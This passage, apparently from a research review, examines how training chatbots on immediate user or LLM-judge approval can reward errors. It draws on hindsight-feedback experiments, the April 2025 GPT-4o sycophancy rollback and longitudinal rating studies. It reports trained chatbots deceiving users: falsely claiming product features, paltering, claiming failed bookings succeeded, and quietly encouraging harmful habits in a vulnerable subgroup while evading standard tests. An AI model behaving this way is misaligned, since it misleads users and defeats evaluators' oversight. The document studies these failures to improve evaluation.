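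Adding raters averages out their disagreements but not the mistakes that most of them share. A test of agreement with the raters gives a judge a higher score for copying those mistakes. Suppose users compare 100 pairs of answers at the end of a conversation and again after acting on the advice, and they change their minds about 20 pairs. Judge A copies their first verdicts exactly. Judge B predicts their later verdicts with 95% accuracy, whether or not the users changed their minds.

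| | Agreement with first verdicts | Agreement with later verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100% | 80% |
| Judge B | 77% | 95% |

A developer who has only the first verdicts will choose judge A. If she then trains judge B to agree with those verdicts more often, she will make it worse at predicting what users end up thinking. Imitating individual raters more closely, as in the work by He and colleagues, has the same drawback, because a judge that imitated a rater perfectly would also reproduce that rater's forecasting errors.

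Feng and colleagues propose testing judges for consistency instead. A judge should give the same verdict when the answers swap places, and if it prefers the first answer to the second and the second to the third, it should prefer the first to the third. The test needs no human verdicts, and a judge's inconsistency on it closely tracked the judge's error rate on questions with known answers. But a judge that always overrates 8K by the same amount would be perfectly consistent, so the test would catch noise and position bias but miss the forecasting error.

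Lai and colleagues avoid relying on human preferences in another way, by testing judges on questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge that have objectively correct answers. On a harder version of these questions, four of five strong judges did no better than chance. Scoring judges against correct answers doesn't reward them for copying human mistakes, but it doesn't work for advice whose value depends on how someone will feel.

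Judges A and B differ most on the 20 pairs about which users changed their minds. A is wrong on all 20, and B is right on 19. Users' ratings change over days and weeks, and a developer can find these pairs only by asking users again after they have acted.

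## Experiments that train models on immediate or later satisfaction

A developer who prefers judge A, the one that copies users' first verdicts, will probably train models with it. Liang and colleagues tested how training on early verdicts affects chatbots' advice. They trained some chatbots on verdicts given before the outcome of a purchase was known, and others on verdicts given afterwards. A language model gave all the verdicts, so the experiment is direct evidence about AI feedback. It applies to human feedback only if people would have given similar verdicts.

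### How the hindsight experiment worked

The main setting is the online shop with the three televisions. The shop sells ten kinds of product, and each conversation is about three items of one kind. Every item has a price and eight features, and its listing may leave a feature unspecified. The chatbot sees the full listings. The customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, needs one particular feature and sees at most the prices. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one of the items or nothing.

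The customer gives feedback by choosing between two shops. With immediate feedback, it chooses right after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, it first decides what to buy, then Llama-3.1-70B simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K, and the customer chooses a shop after seeing that outcome. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the item it bought.

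Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training verdicts for each setting and used them to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chatbots, either by reinforcement learning against a reward model or by direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with the judge's 1-to-5 ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. True utility follows the scoring rule described earlier, in which an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0.

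| Training method | Verdicts given | Judge's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained on immediate verdicts earned nearly perfect ratings, but its simulated customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Their average true utility was −0.71, and only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they needed. True utility fell during training as the ratings rose. Training on verdicts given after the outcome made utility positive, although the ratings were lower.

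The same pattern appeared when Llama-3-8B gave advice about restaurants and online courses. In the shop, reinforcement learning on immediate verdicts did more damage than DPO. This may be because the chatbot keeps writing new answers during reinforcement learning, so it has more chances to produce claims that the reward model overrates.

The effects also appeared outside shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate verdicts, and 58% after training on hindsight verdicts.

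### Whether people gave the same verdicts

In a separate study, Liang and colleagues checked their AI judge against people. For each of ten scenarios from the training set, 30 participants talked to both shops' chatbots, decided what to buy, and chose the better shop. The judge's choice matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. A judge that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would match it on all ten in about 5% of such studies. The majority vote also doesn't show how divided people were, since a 16–14 split counts the same as a unanimous choice. Still, the result makes it plausible that training on people's immediate verdicts would have changed the chatbot in a similar way.

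The judge may have scored more generously than people did, even if both agreed about which shop was better. According to a follow-up paper from the same group, the judge gave the top score of 5 to more than 80% of answers after training on immediate feedback, so its average must have been at least 4.2. In the main human test, people gave a chatbot trained this way an average of 3.74. However, the two averages may come from different training runs and scenarios.

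### The test with 200 participants

The main human test compared two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on the AI judge's verdicts, one on immediate verdicts and the other on verdicts made with partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans online, assigned 100 to each version, and spread each group across the same ten shopping scenarios.

Participants saw a list of items with hidden features and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price, and the chatbot replied with answers it had written in advance. After that, they bought an item or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

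| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Learning the outcome lowered the first chatbot's average rating by 1.09 points and left the second's practically unchanged. Participants' immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase met the requirement for the second chatbot, but not for the first.

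The difference in later ratings is too large to be explained by chance in which participants used which chatbot. But the reported significance levels are consistent with a test that treats all 100 people in each group as independent, even though they shared ten scenarios and the same prepared answers. The result is therefore less certain for new products than the tiny p-values imply. Liang and colleagues do, however, report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did better consistently across the scenarios.

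The test also had no group using the original chatbot, without either kind of training. It shows that hindsight training led to better advice than immediate training, but only the simulated results show that immediate training made the advice worse than the original chatbot's.

### What the customers got wrong

The participants spent no money and took no television home. Half of them finished the study in under five minutes, so the "later" rating came moments after the first. Between the two ratings, buyers learned a fact about the product. The study therefore shows that immediate approval is a bad training target when users can't check what they are told. It doesn't show that anyone mispredicted their feelings about an accurately described product.

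The follow-up paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, makes the factual nature of the error clearer. The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest item and counted how often it claimed that the item had the feature the customer wanted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the listing stated | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training on immediate verdicts |
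|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training didn't seem to make the chatbot worse at reading the listings. The researchers also asked it a multiple-choice question about each item and used the probability it assigned to "true" as an estimate of its belief. The size of the correlation between these probabilities and the chatbot's claims to customers fell by about 0.29 after training, so its claims had come to depend less on what it would answer when asked directly.

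Paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, also became more harmful. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering in an answer lowered the customer's utility by 0.49 on average, holding other kinds of misleading language constant. After training, it lowered utility by 0.89, more than unverified claims did. A judge that checks each sentence for accuracy could miss paltering, but one that learns what the customer ended up with is more likely to penalise it. The categories are rough, though, as OpenAI's o3-mini did the labelling and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

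### If the simulator makes the same mistake

Outcomes in the shop were easy to simulate, because what mattered was whether an item had a feature. Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker simulator, the same Llama-2-7B model that they were training as the chatbot. With reinforcement learning, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when Llama-3.1-70B simulated the outcomes. Even the less accurate simulator evidently reversed most of the damage.

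That test doesn't cover a simulator that shares the judge's errors. The buyer of option B was wrong about both the resolution (+4) and her feelings (−1). If a judge shared both errors, a simulator that revealed the resolution would correct only the first.

Hindsight may not help at all if the chatbot told the truth. Suppose the buyer chooses option C, which does have 8K, and predicts she will rate it 5, but rates it 3 after a month of watching the news. The simulated outcome correctly shows that the set has 8K. If it also shows her delighted with the picture, or if the judge assumes she is, the judge will still give a 5 after seeing it. Training will then keep favouring advice to buy 8K sets for people who hardly notice the difference. The developer may even trust these ratings more because the judge gave them after seeing an outcome, although that outcome was simulated.

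Shared errors seem likely when one model plays the customer, simulates the outcome and acts as judge, as Llama-3.1-70B did in the main experiment. A researcher could test for this by instructing the judge and the simulator to overvalue 8K resolution, then scoring purchases by the preferences of customers who don't care about it. If hindsight training doesn't correct the shared error, the chatbot should keep selling these customers 8K TVs.

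An older experiment, from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), shows what can happen when the simulated aftermath of a choice is too positive. A language model played users who asked a chatbot whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The users then acted and continued the conversation. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it, which could raise their ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

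Williams and colleagues call this part of their set-up unrealistic. But the feedback came after the user had acted, and training on it still made the advice worse. A milder version of the same problem could occur with real users if a developer asked for their later ratings while they still felt the pleasure but before the bad effects appeared.

### Training on users' approval

In the other parts of the experiment, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down without learning how things had turned out. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. They then trained the model to answer more as it had in the good ones and less as it had in the bad ones.

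Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. As with the false claim about 8K, users approve only until they find out the truth.

In another setting, users discussed personal problems, and some of them gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. A small average forecasting error can therefore hide a large one among users whose early ratings are easiest to win, so an evaluator should look at groups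 of users separately.

Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness among the reasons real users might reward bad answers, since the harm may appear only after users give their feedback. They did not study real users, but they cite a study by Wen and others (2024) that used real people as raters. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead the raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

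Filtering the training data with an LLM judge only partly solved the problem. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that contained harmful advice. In the booking task, the judge could catch obvious lies, and the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the judge often missed this subtler steering.

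In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account among public ones that attribute such problems to too much weight on short-term preference signals. Such an account is useful because it concerns a product with real users, but a company can't isolate one cause of a change the way a controlled experiment can. *Position* (2026), which calls for developers to train models for users' well-being, contends that ratings from a single session reward immediate emotional relief and smooth conversation at the expense of longer-term outcomes. It argues for collecting later ratings but doesn't test what they would change.

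### Do people, reward models and judges favour flattery?

Flattery may earn a high immediate rating without improving later outcomes. If raters prefer it, reward models trained on their ratings could learn to reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three large collections of human judgments. They had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user, then compared the answers people chose with those they rejected.

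In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects verdicts from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

The collections differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and 2.3 in the other direction in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. Chatbot Arena's large gap fits this conjecture, since its users rate answers to their own questions, but the collections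 also differ in their raters, questions and instructions.

Users know best how satisfied they are, but flattery may sway their first ratings more easily than those of other raters, which complicates training on satisfaction. Asking users again after they have acted on the response could help, if the flattery has worn off by then.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggested an answer. All five showed a significant tendency to favour agreement with the user, including when the user was wrong, though four newer models did much better than an older one.

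LLM judges may choose flattering answers more often than people do. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. GPT-4o wrote two versions of an answer to each, one more flattering than the other, and three people voted on each pair. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and four reward models favored it at a similar rate. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time.

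People had no overall preference for flattery in these pairs, so the judges' preference for it would not count as an amplified human error. The reward models had learned from preference data and still chose flattering answers at close to the human rate, which makes human verdicts a less likely source of the judges' preference. However, the reward models often preferred the flattering version in different pairs than people did. The study has no later ratings, so it can't show whether the judges were wrong about what would eventually satisfy users.

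Telling a judge to avoid flattery may not stop it from rewarding flattery. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for separate traits, and sycophancy received a positive weight. The judge may have rewarded sycophancy itself, or something that often accompanies it, such as warmth, that the other scores didn't fully capture. The paper's remedy is to refit the reward model so that undesirable traits can't have positive weights. A developer could do the same with promises of future happiness, but would first have to know which were exaggerated.

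### Whether training makes a forecasting error grow

"Amplification" can refer to two results that require different evidence. A judge may make a larger error than people do, or training may increase users' own error. In the second case, for example, users might overestimate their later satisfaction by 0.3 points after talking to the original chatbot and by 0.9 points after talking to one trained on a judge's verdicts.

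No published experiment appears to have shown either result for errors about feelings. The test with 200 participants comes closest to showing the second. After the outcome, average ratings fell by 1.09 points for one chatbot and rose by 0.02 for the other, so the type of verdict used in training affected how much ratings changed. But the participants rated the service and did not predict their later satisfaction, the comparison left out the original chatbot, and false claims about products can explain the drop.

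Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that a bias in a judge's instructions can spread to a model through AI feedback. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a judge to reward sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote scoring instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it anyway. Those for social harmony, for instance, favoured answers that avoid correcting a user's factual errors.

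For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. They then measured how often each copy agreed with users when it shouldn't have:

| Training steps | Gap between the two kinds of copy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

After 1,000 steps, the average rates were 39.9% for copies trained to emphasise the values and 36.9% for copies trained on the opposites. The rate for a copy trained with neutral instructions was 37.9%. The effect was small, but all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. It was specific to values chosen because they were likely to cause it. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

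Both copies in a pair start as the same model, so any difference between their judges' instructions should make them differ more as training continues. The growing gap shows that the copies learned what their judges rewarded. The researchers call this amplification, but it doesn't fit either of the senses above. To show that the copies exaggerated what they learned, the researchers would have needed to measure the judges' bias and the copies' behaviour on the same scale. The comparison also doesn't include people, so it can't show whether a judge was more biased than a human rater would have been.

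Not every agreeable answer comes from approval training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. All four base models already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was right, and they generally shifted more for a professor than for a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training seldom changed the direction of such comparisons.

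Yao and colleagues could test whether three of the four base models gave in to a user's objection. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," these models mostly kept their correct answers, but every version trained further from them gave up its answers more often. Preference training didn't always cause this increase. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to give in was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at each later stage.

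A forecasting error could also come from more than one stage of training. If a chatbot oversells televisions after training on a judge's verdicts, the verdicts may have caused the habit, but it could also date from pretraining or from the example answers. To find out, an evaluator would need to collect users' predictions and later ratings for the chatbot at each stage, including just before it was trained on the verdicts.

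## Users' ratings of AI over days and weeks

Very few studies have had people rate the same AI answer before and after acting on it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser tool called BITE for this purpose and tried it with eight people for two weeks. Larger trials have followed thousands of users for up to a month, but in nearly all of them users rated something other than the original answer, such as that day's conversation or their own mood. These trials still show what can change a rating besides the outcome of acting on an answer.

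### Rating the same conversation twice

BITE works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation is about one of nine practical topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, the tool asks the user to rate it on five-point scales for qualities such as relevance, clarity and trust. It asks again if she later opens a Gmail message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation:

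overlap = number of words found in both texts / number of different words in the two texts together

The overlap has to exceed 0.5. If a conversation uses 80 different words and an email uses 70, they must share at least 51. A conversation with 300 different words can never match an email with 100, because even if all 100 appear in the conversation, the overlap is only 0.33. Short booking confirmations will therefore often not match long conversations about a trip. An email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues treat it only as a sign that she may have.

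The tool captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. For 71 conversations it collected both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

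Users mostly rated the AI less favourably over time, but the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. If 29 independent clarity ratings were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all of them falling would be about 1 in 500 million, yet the p-value is 0.068. The researchers' test gives exactly that value when four people's averages fall and nobody else's changes, so they probably compared one average per person. That is sensible because one person's ratings tend to move together, but it means the sample is eight people rather than 71 conversations.

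The researchers tested five qualities, and only trust had a p-value below 0.05. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The scale could also explain some of the drop, because a rating that starts at 5 can't go up. The study shows that a browser tool can collect later ratings and that some people revise their views within two days, but it can't show how much users in general overrate answers at first.

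Interviews with the participants suggest several reasons for the revisions. Some had tried the advice, and others had checked it. One woman followed a recipe, found parts of it confusing and was disappointed by the meal, although she had not rated that conversation in BITE. An estate agent confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. The repeated questions also made one participant notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her.

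A user can learn how satisfying advice is to follow only by trying it. Checking the advice corrects a mistake about the facts, and repeated questions could lower her trust even in advice that worked. The first rating also wasn't a prediction of the second, so the difference between them isn't strictly a forecasting error.

### Mistakes that users never discover

A later rating can correct an early mistake only if the user discovers the mistake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which Claude might have led them to believe something false, or might have taken over a moral judgement or a personal decision.

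Approval was lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgement or decision. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". When users seemed to have acted on a false belief, approval stayed higher than usual, presumably because they still held the belief. Similarly, a television buyer who never notices that her picture is only 4K may keep rating the shop's advice a 5.

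These rates come from different conversations, so they don't show whether any one person's opinion changed. People who return to a chat after something has gone wrong may also be more likely to mention what they did, which would make acting on Claude's advice look worse than it usually is.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew for sycophancy combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

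OpenAI has not published how it weighted the signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering one 1.5 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points higher overall. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher. Changing the weights alone can therefore reverse which answer training favours.

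Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. No test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the new version because the users' response was positive. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because the trial itself measured thumbs ratings, among other things.

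OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. In the shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure this, and the longer account's list of changes doesn't include it.

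The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can favour a model that its developer rejects within days, but weaker evidence that users mispredicted their satisfaction. OpenAI doesn't report following up with the people in its trial, and they may have kept liking the update.

### Whether following advice made people happier

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

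Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% did. But 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice, so some people were probably counting trivial suggestions, and some may have answered that way to be helpful.

People who discussed a problem at first had lower well-being than people who discussed hobbies, but by the second survey there was no difference. A developer who measured well-being only at the end of the conversation would have thought the advice did harm, so early measurements can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

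The trial can't establish whether the advice was good. Well-being depends on a person's whole life, and one 20-minute conversation is unlikely to change it measurably three weeks later. As in the dispute over impact bias, people might answer a question about the advice differently from one about their life in general. For example, someone might be very glad that a chatbot told her to see a dentist but be no happier overall.

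### Getting used to a chatbot

Ratings can also change because the novelty wears off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, jokey and eager to form a relationship. Half the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed UK policy.

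In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the friendlier versions drifted down and those of the colder ones drifted up. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout the month.

Participants rated each conversation only on the day it took place, so the change most likely reflects habit rather than the results of any advice. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The friendlier versions were still rated higher after a month, so the first ratings exaggerated the gap but ranked the versions correctly. That exaggeration would matter to a developer choosing between friendliness and some other improvement. An improvement that added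 6 points in every session would raise ratings less than friendliness in the first session but more in the twentieth.

Tracking how much people use a chatbot, as OpenAI did in its trial, might not avoid the problem. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 23% of participants grew sadder about each week's conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Such people might keep coming back without being satisfied. On average, a month with the friendlier versions made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

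The appeal of a flattering chatbot may fade more slowly than that of a friendly one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans early in 2026. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People felt more understood by the sycophantic version from the start, and this feeling grew over the trial. They also consistently found it more helpful than the others. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the friendlier versions.

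The two trials differ in their models, topics and questions, so it's hard to say why the results conflict. The conflict suggests that a developer can't correct early ratings by subtracting a standard amount for novelty. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were flattered again in every session, so their ratings can't show whether someone who was flattered about a plan to end a friendship would still approve of the conversation after ending it.

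The sycophantic version may have had a downside that ratings of the chatbot did not capture. Over the three weeks, its users rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

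### Memory and dropout

To test whether a chatbot earns better ratings over time by getting to know the user, Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants one that remembered earlier conversations. The memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that remembered previous days, some used one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one with neither. Changes in how useful, competent and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

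The user's memory is harder to control. Two days after a conversation, she may have forgotten what the chatbot told her, or she may remember her first rating and repeat it. To help her remember the conversation, BITE shows her the original exchange again, along with a summary of what she has looked at since. This may also draw her attention to sources that contradicted the chatbot.

Dropout can change an average rating even if nobody's opinion changes. If 100 people give a chatbot an average of 60, and the 20 least satisfied, who average 40, leave the study, the average of the remaining 80 is 65. Akbulut and colleagues' 4,960 conversations come to exactly five per person, so their results leave out people who missed a day. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end, and 84% of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot users completed every session.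 Dropout didn't differ noticeably between chatbot versions in either trial, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between chatbots.

BITE is missing more data, since 111 of its 182 conversations lack at least one of the two ratings. Users could ignore the requests for ratings, and many conversations may never have been matched to an email. If people were more likely to respond when something had gone wrong, the remaining 71 pairs of ratings would overstate how often users become disappointed.

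### When people expect too little

Only one of these projects asked people to predict how an AI system would make them feel. The third study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 minutes with a chatbot to other ways of spending the time. It ran in April 2023 with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Participants predicted how much more or less lonely and connected they would feel afterwards, then reported how they did feel. The combined scale runs from 0 (least lonely) to 100 (most lonely).

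| 15 minutes spent | Expected loneliness | Reported loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI chatbot | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| With a chatbot they took for a person | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| With another person | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| On YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People who talked to the chatbot felt about 9 points less lonely than they had expected. Impact bias would have led them to expect too much, not too little. If 50 on the scale means no change, they predicted an improvement of 6 points and reported one of 16. A judge that copied their forecasts would underrate the chatbot.

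The error may have little to do with AI, since people underestimated YouTube by almost as much. The chatbot group had only 54 people. The researchers excluded about half of all recruits, mostly over one confusing question, although including them gave similar results. The "later" report came just 15 minutes after the prediction, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit lasts.

De Freitas and colleagues ran a longer study in April 2024, using GPT-4. For a week, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after. Another 246 people only imagined doing so and predicted the ratings. They predicted an average drop of 4.37 points per session, while the actual drop averaged 5.91. This difference was significant (p = 0.003) only in a test that treated one person's seven days as seven people. It was not significant in the analysis that allowed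 for repeated answers (p = 0.17), or on any single day.

A third group of 362 people reported their loneliness each day without using the chatbot. They also became less lonely over the week, so the chatbot doesn't explain the general decline. People who had just finished a chat were still about 5 points less lonely than this group. Chatbot users dropped out at a higher rate (23%) than the comparison group (14%), but including the dropouts gave similar results.

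A two-week trial with 296 new university students found no such benefit. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. The researchers had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the fellow student, so this time the forecast was too optimistic, though it came from experts rather than users.

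The results can all be true if a chat relieves loneliness for a few minutes or hours but not for weeks. A user could then underestimate how much better she will feel right after a conversation and overestimate how good she will feel at the end of the month. Whether a judge's forecast is too high or too low would depend on when the user gives the later rating.

Surveys of ordinary users can't settle the longer-term question. Dunigan Folk, a psychologist who has studied chatbots and loneliness, told 404 Media that in one such study, increases in chatbot use predicted slightly greater isolation later, and increases in isolation predicted slightly more chatbot use. Folk pointed out that something else in people's lives could be causing both.

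### No forecasts from judges

Neither these studies nor OpenAI's two accounts report an LLM judge's forecast of users' later satisfaction. Several studies used language models for other purposes. Luettgau and colleagues used them to rate how serious each problem was and how hard the advice would be to reverse. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score how strongly 100 AI models sought a relationship with the user, and Ibrahim and colleagues used an LLM judge to check that their chatbots flattered or challenged people as intended. In BITE, a Llama model only sorted conversations by topic and summarised browsing.

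Researchers could still ask a judge for forecasts based on the conversations saved from these trials. If a judge read the first sessions from Kirk and colleagues' trial and predicted that users would still find the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging in the twentieth session, it would be failing to account for users getting used to them. But it would be unclear whether people make the same error, because nobody asked the participants to predict their own ratings.

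## How to measure an inherited forecasting error

To detect an inherited forecasting error, researchers need three numbers for each AI answer: the user's forecast of her own satisfaction, a judge's forecast based on the same information, and the rating she gives later.

### Collecting the three numbers

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their slides are ready for a presentation next week. For each draft, the researchers prepare a reassuring answer that says the slides are ready and a candid answer that names the two weakest slides. Each person sees only one of the answers, chosen at random.

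After reading it, she predicts on a scale from 0 to 100 how satisfied she will be with the advice in two weeks (F). An LLM judge reads the same slides and conversation and makes the same prediction for her (J). Two weeks later, she rates the advice (H). All three questions should have the same wording and ask about the advice, not about happiness in general.

The researchers should also collect the user's immediate rating and the judge's ordinary verdict, since either may differ from the forecast. Asking about satisfaction and dissatisfaction in separate prompts would cancel most of the effect of wording. Running each prompt several times would show how much the judge's answers vary by chance.

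Even when researchers match the information carefully, the user knows more about herself than the judge does. A few outside readers could predict her rating from exactly what the judge sees. If the judge's error is larger than the user's but about the same as the outside readers', missing information may explain the difference between the judge and the user. Making a forecast could also change how the user later rates the advice, so a random group of users should skip the forecast and give only the later rating.

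### The error ratio

The simplest way to compare the judge's error with the human one is

error ratio = mean(J − H) / mean(F − H)

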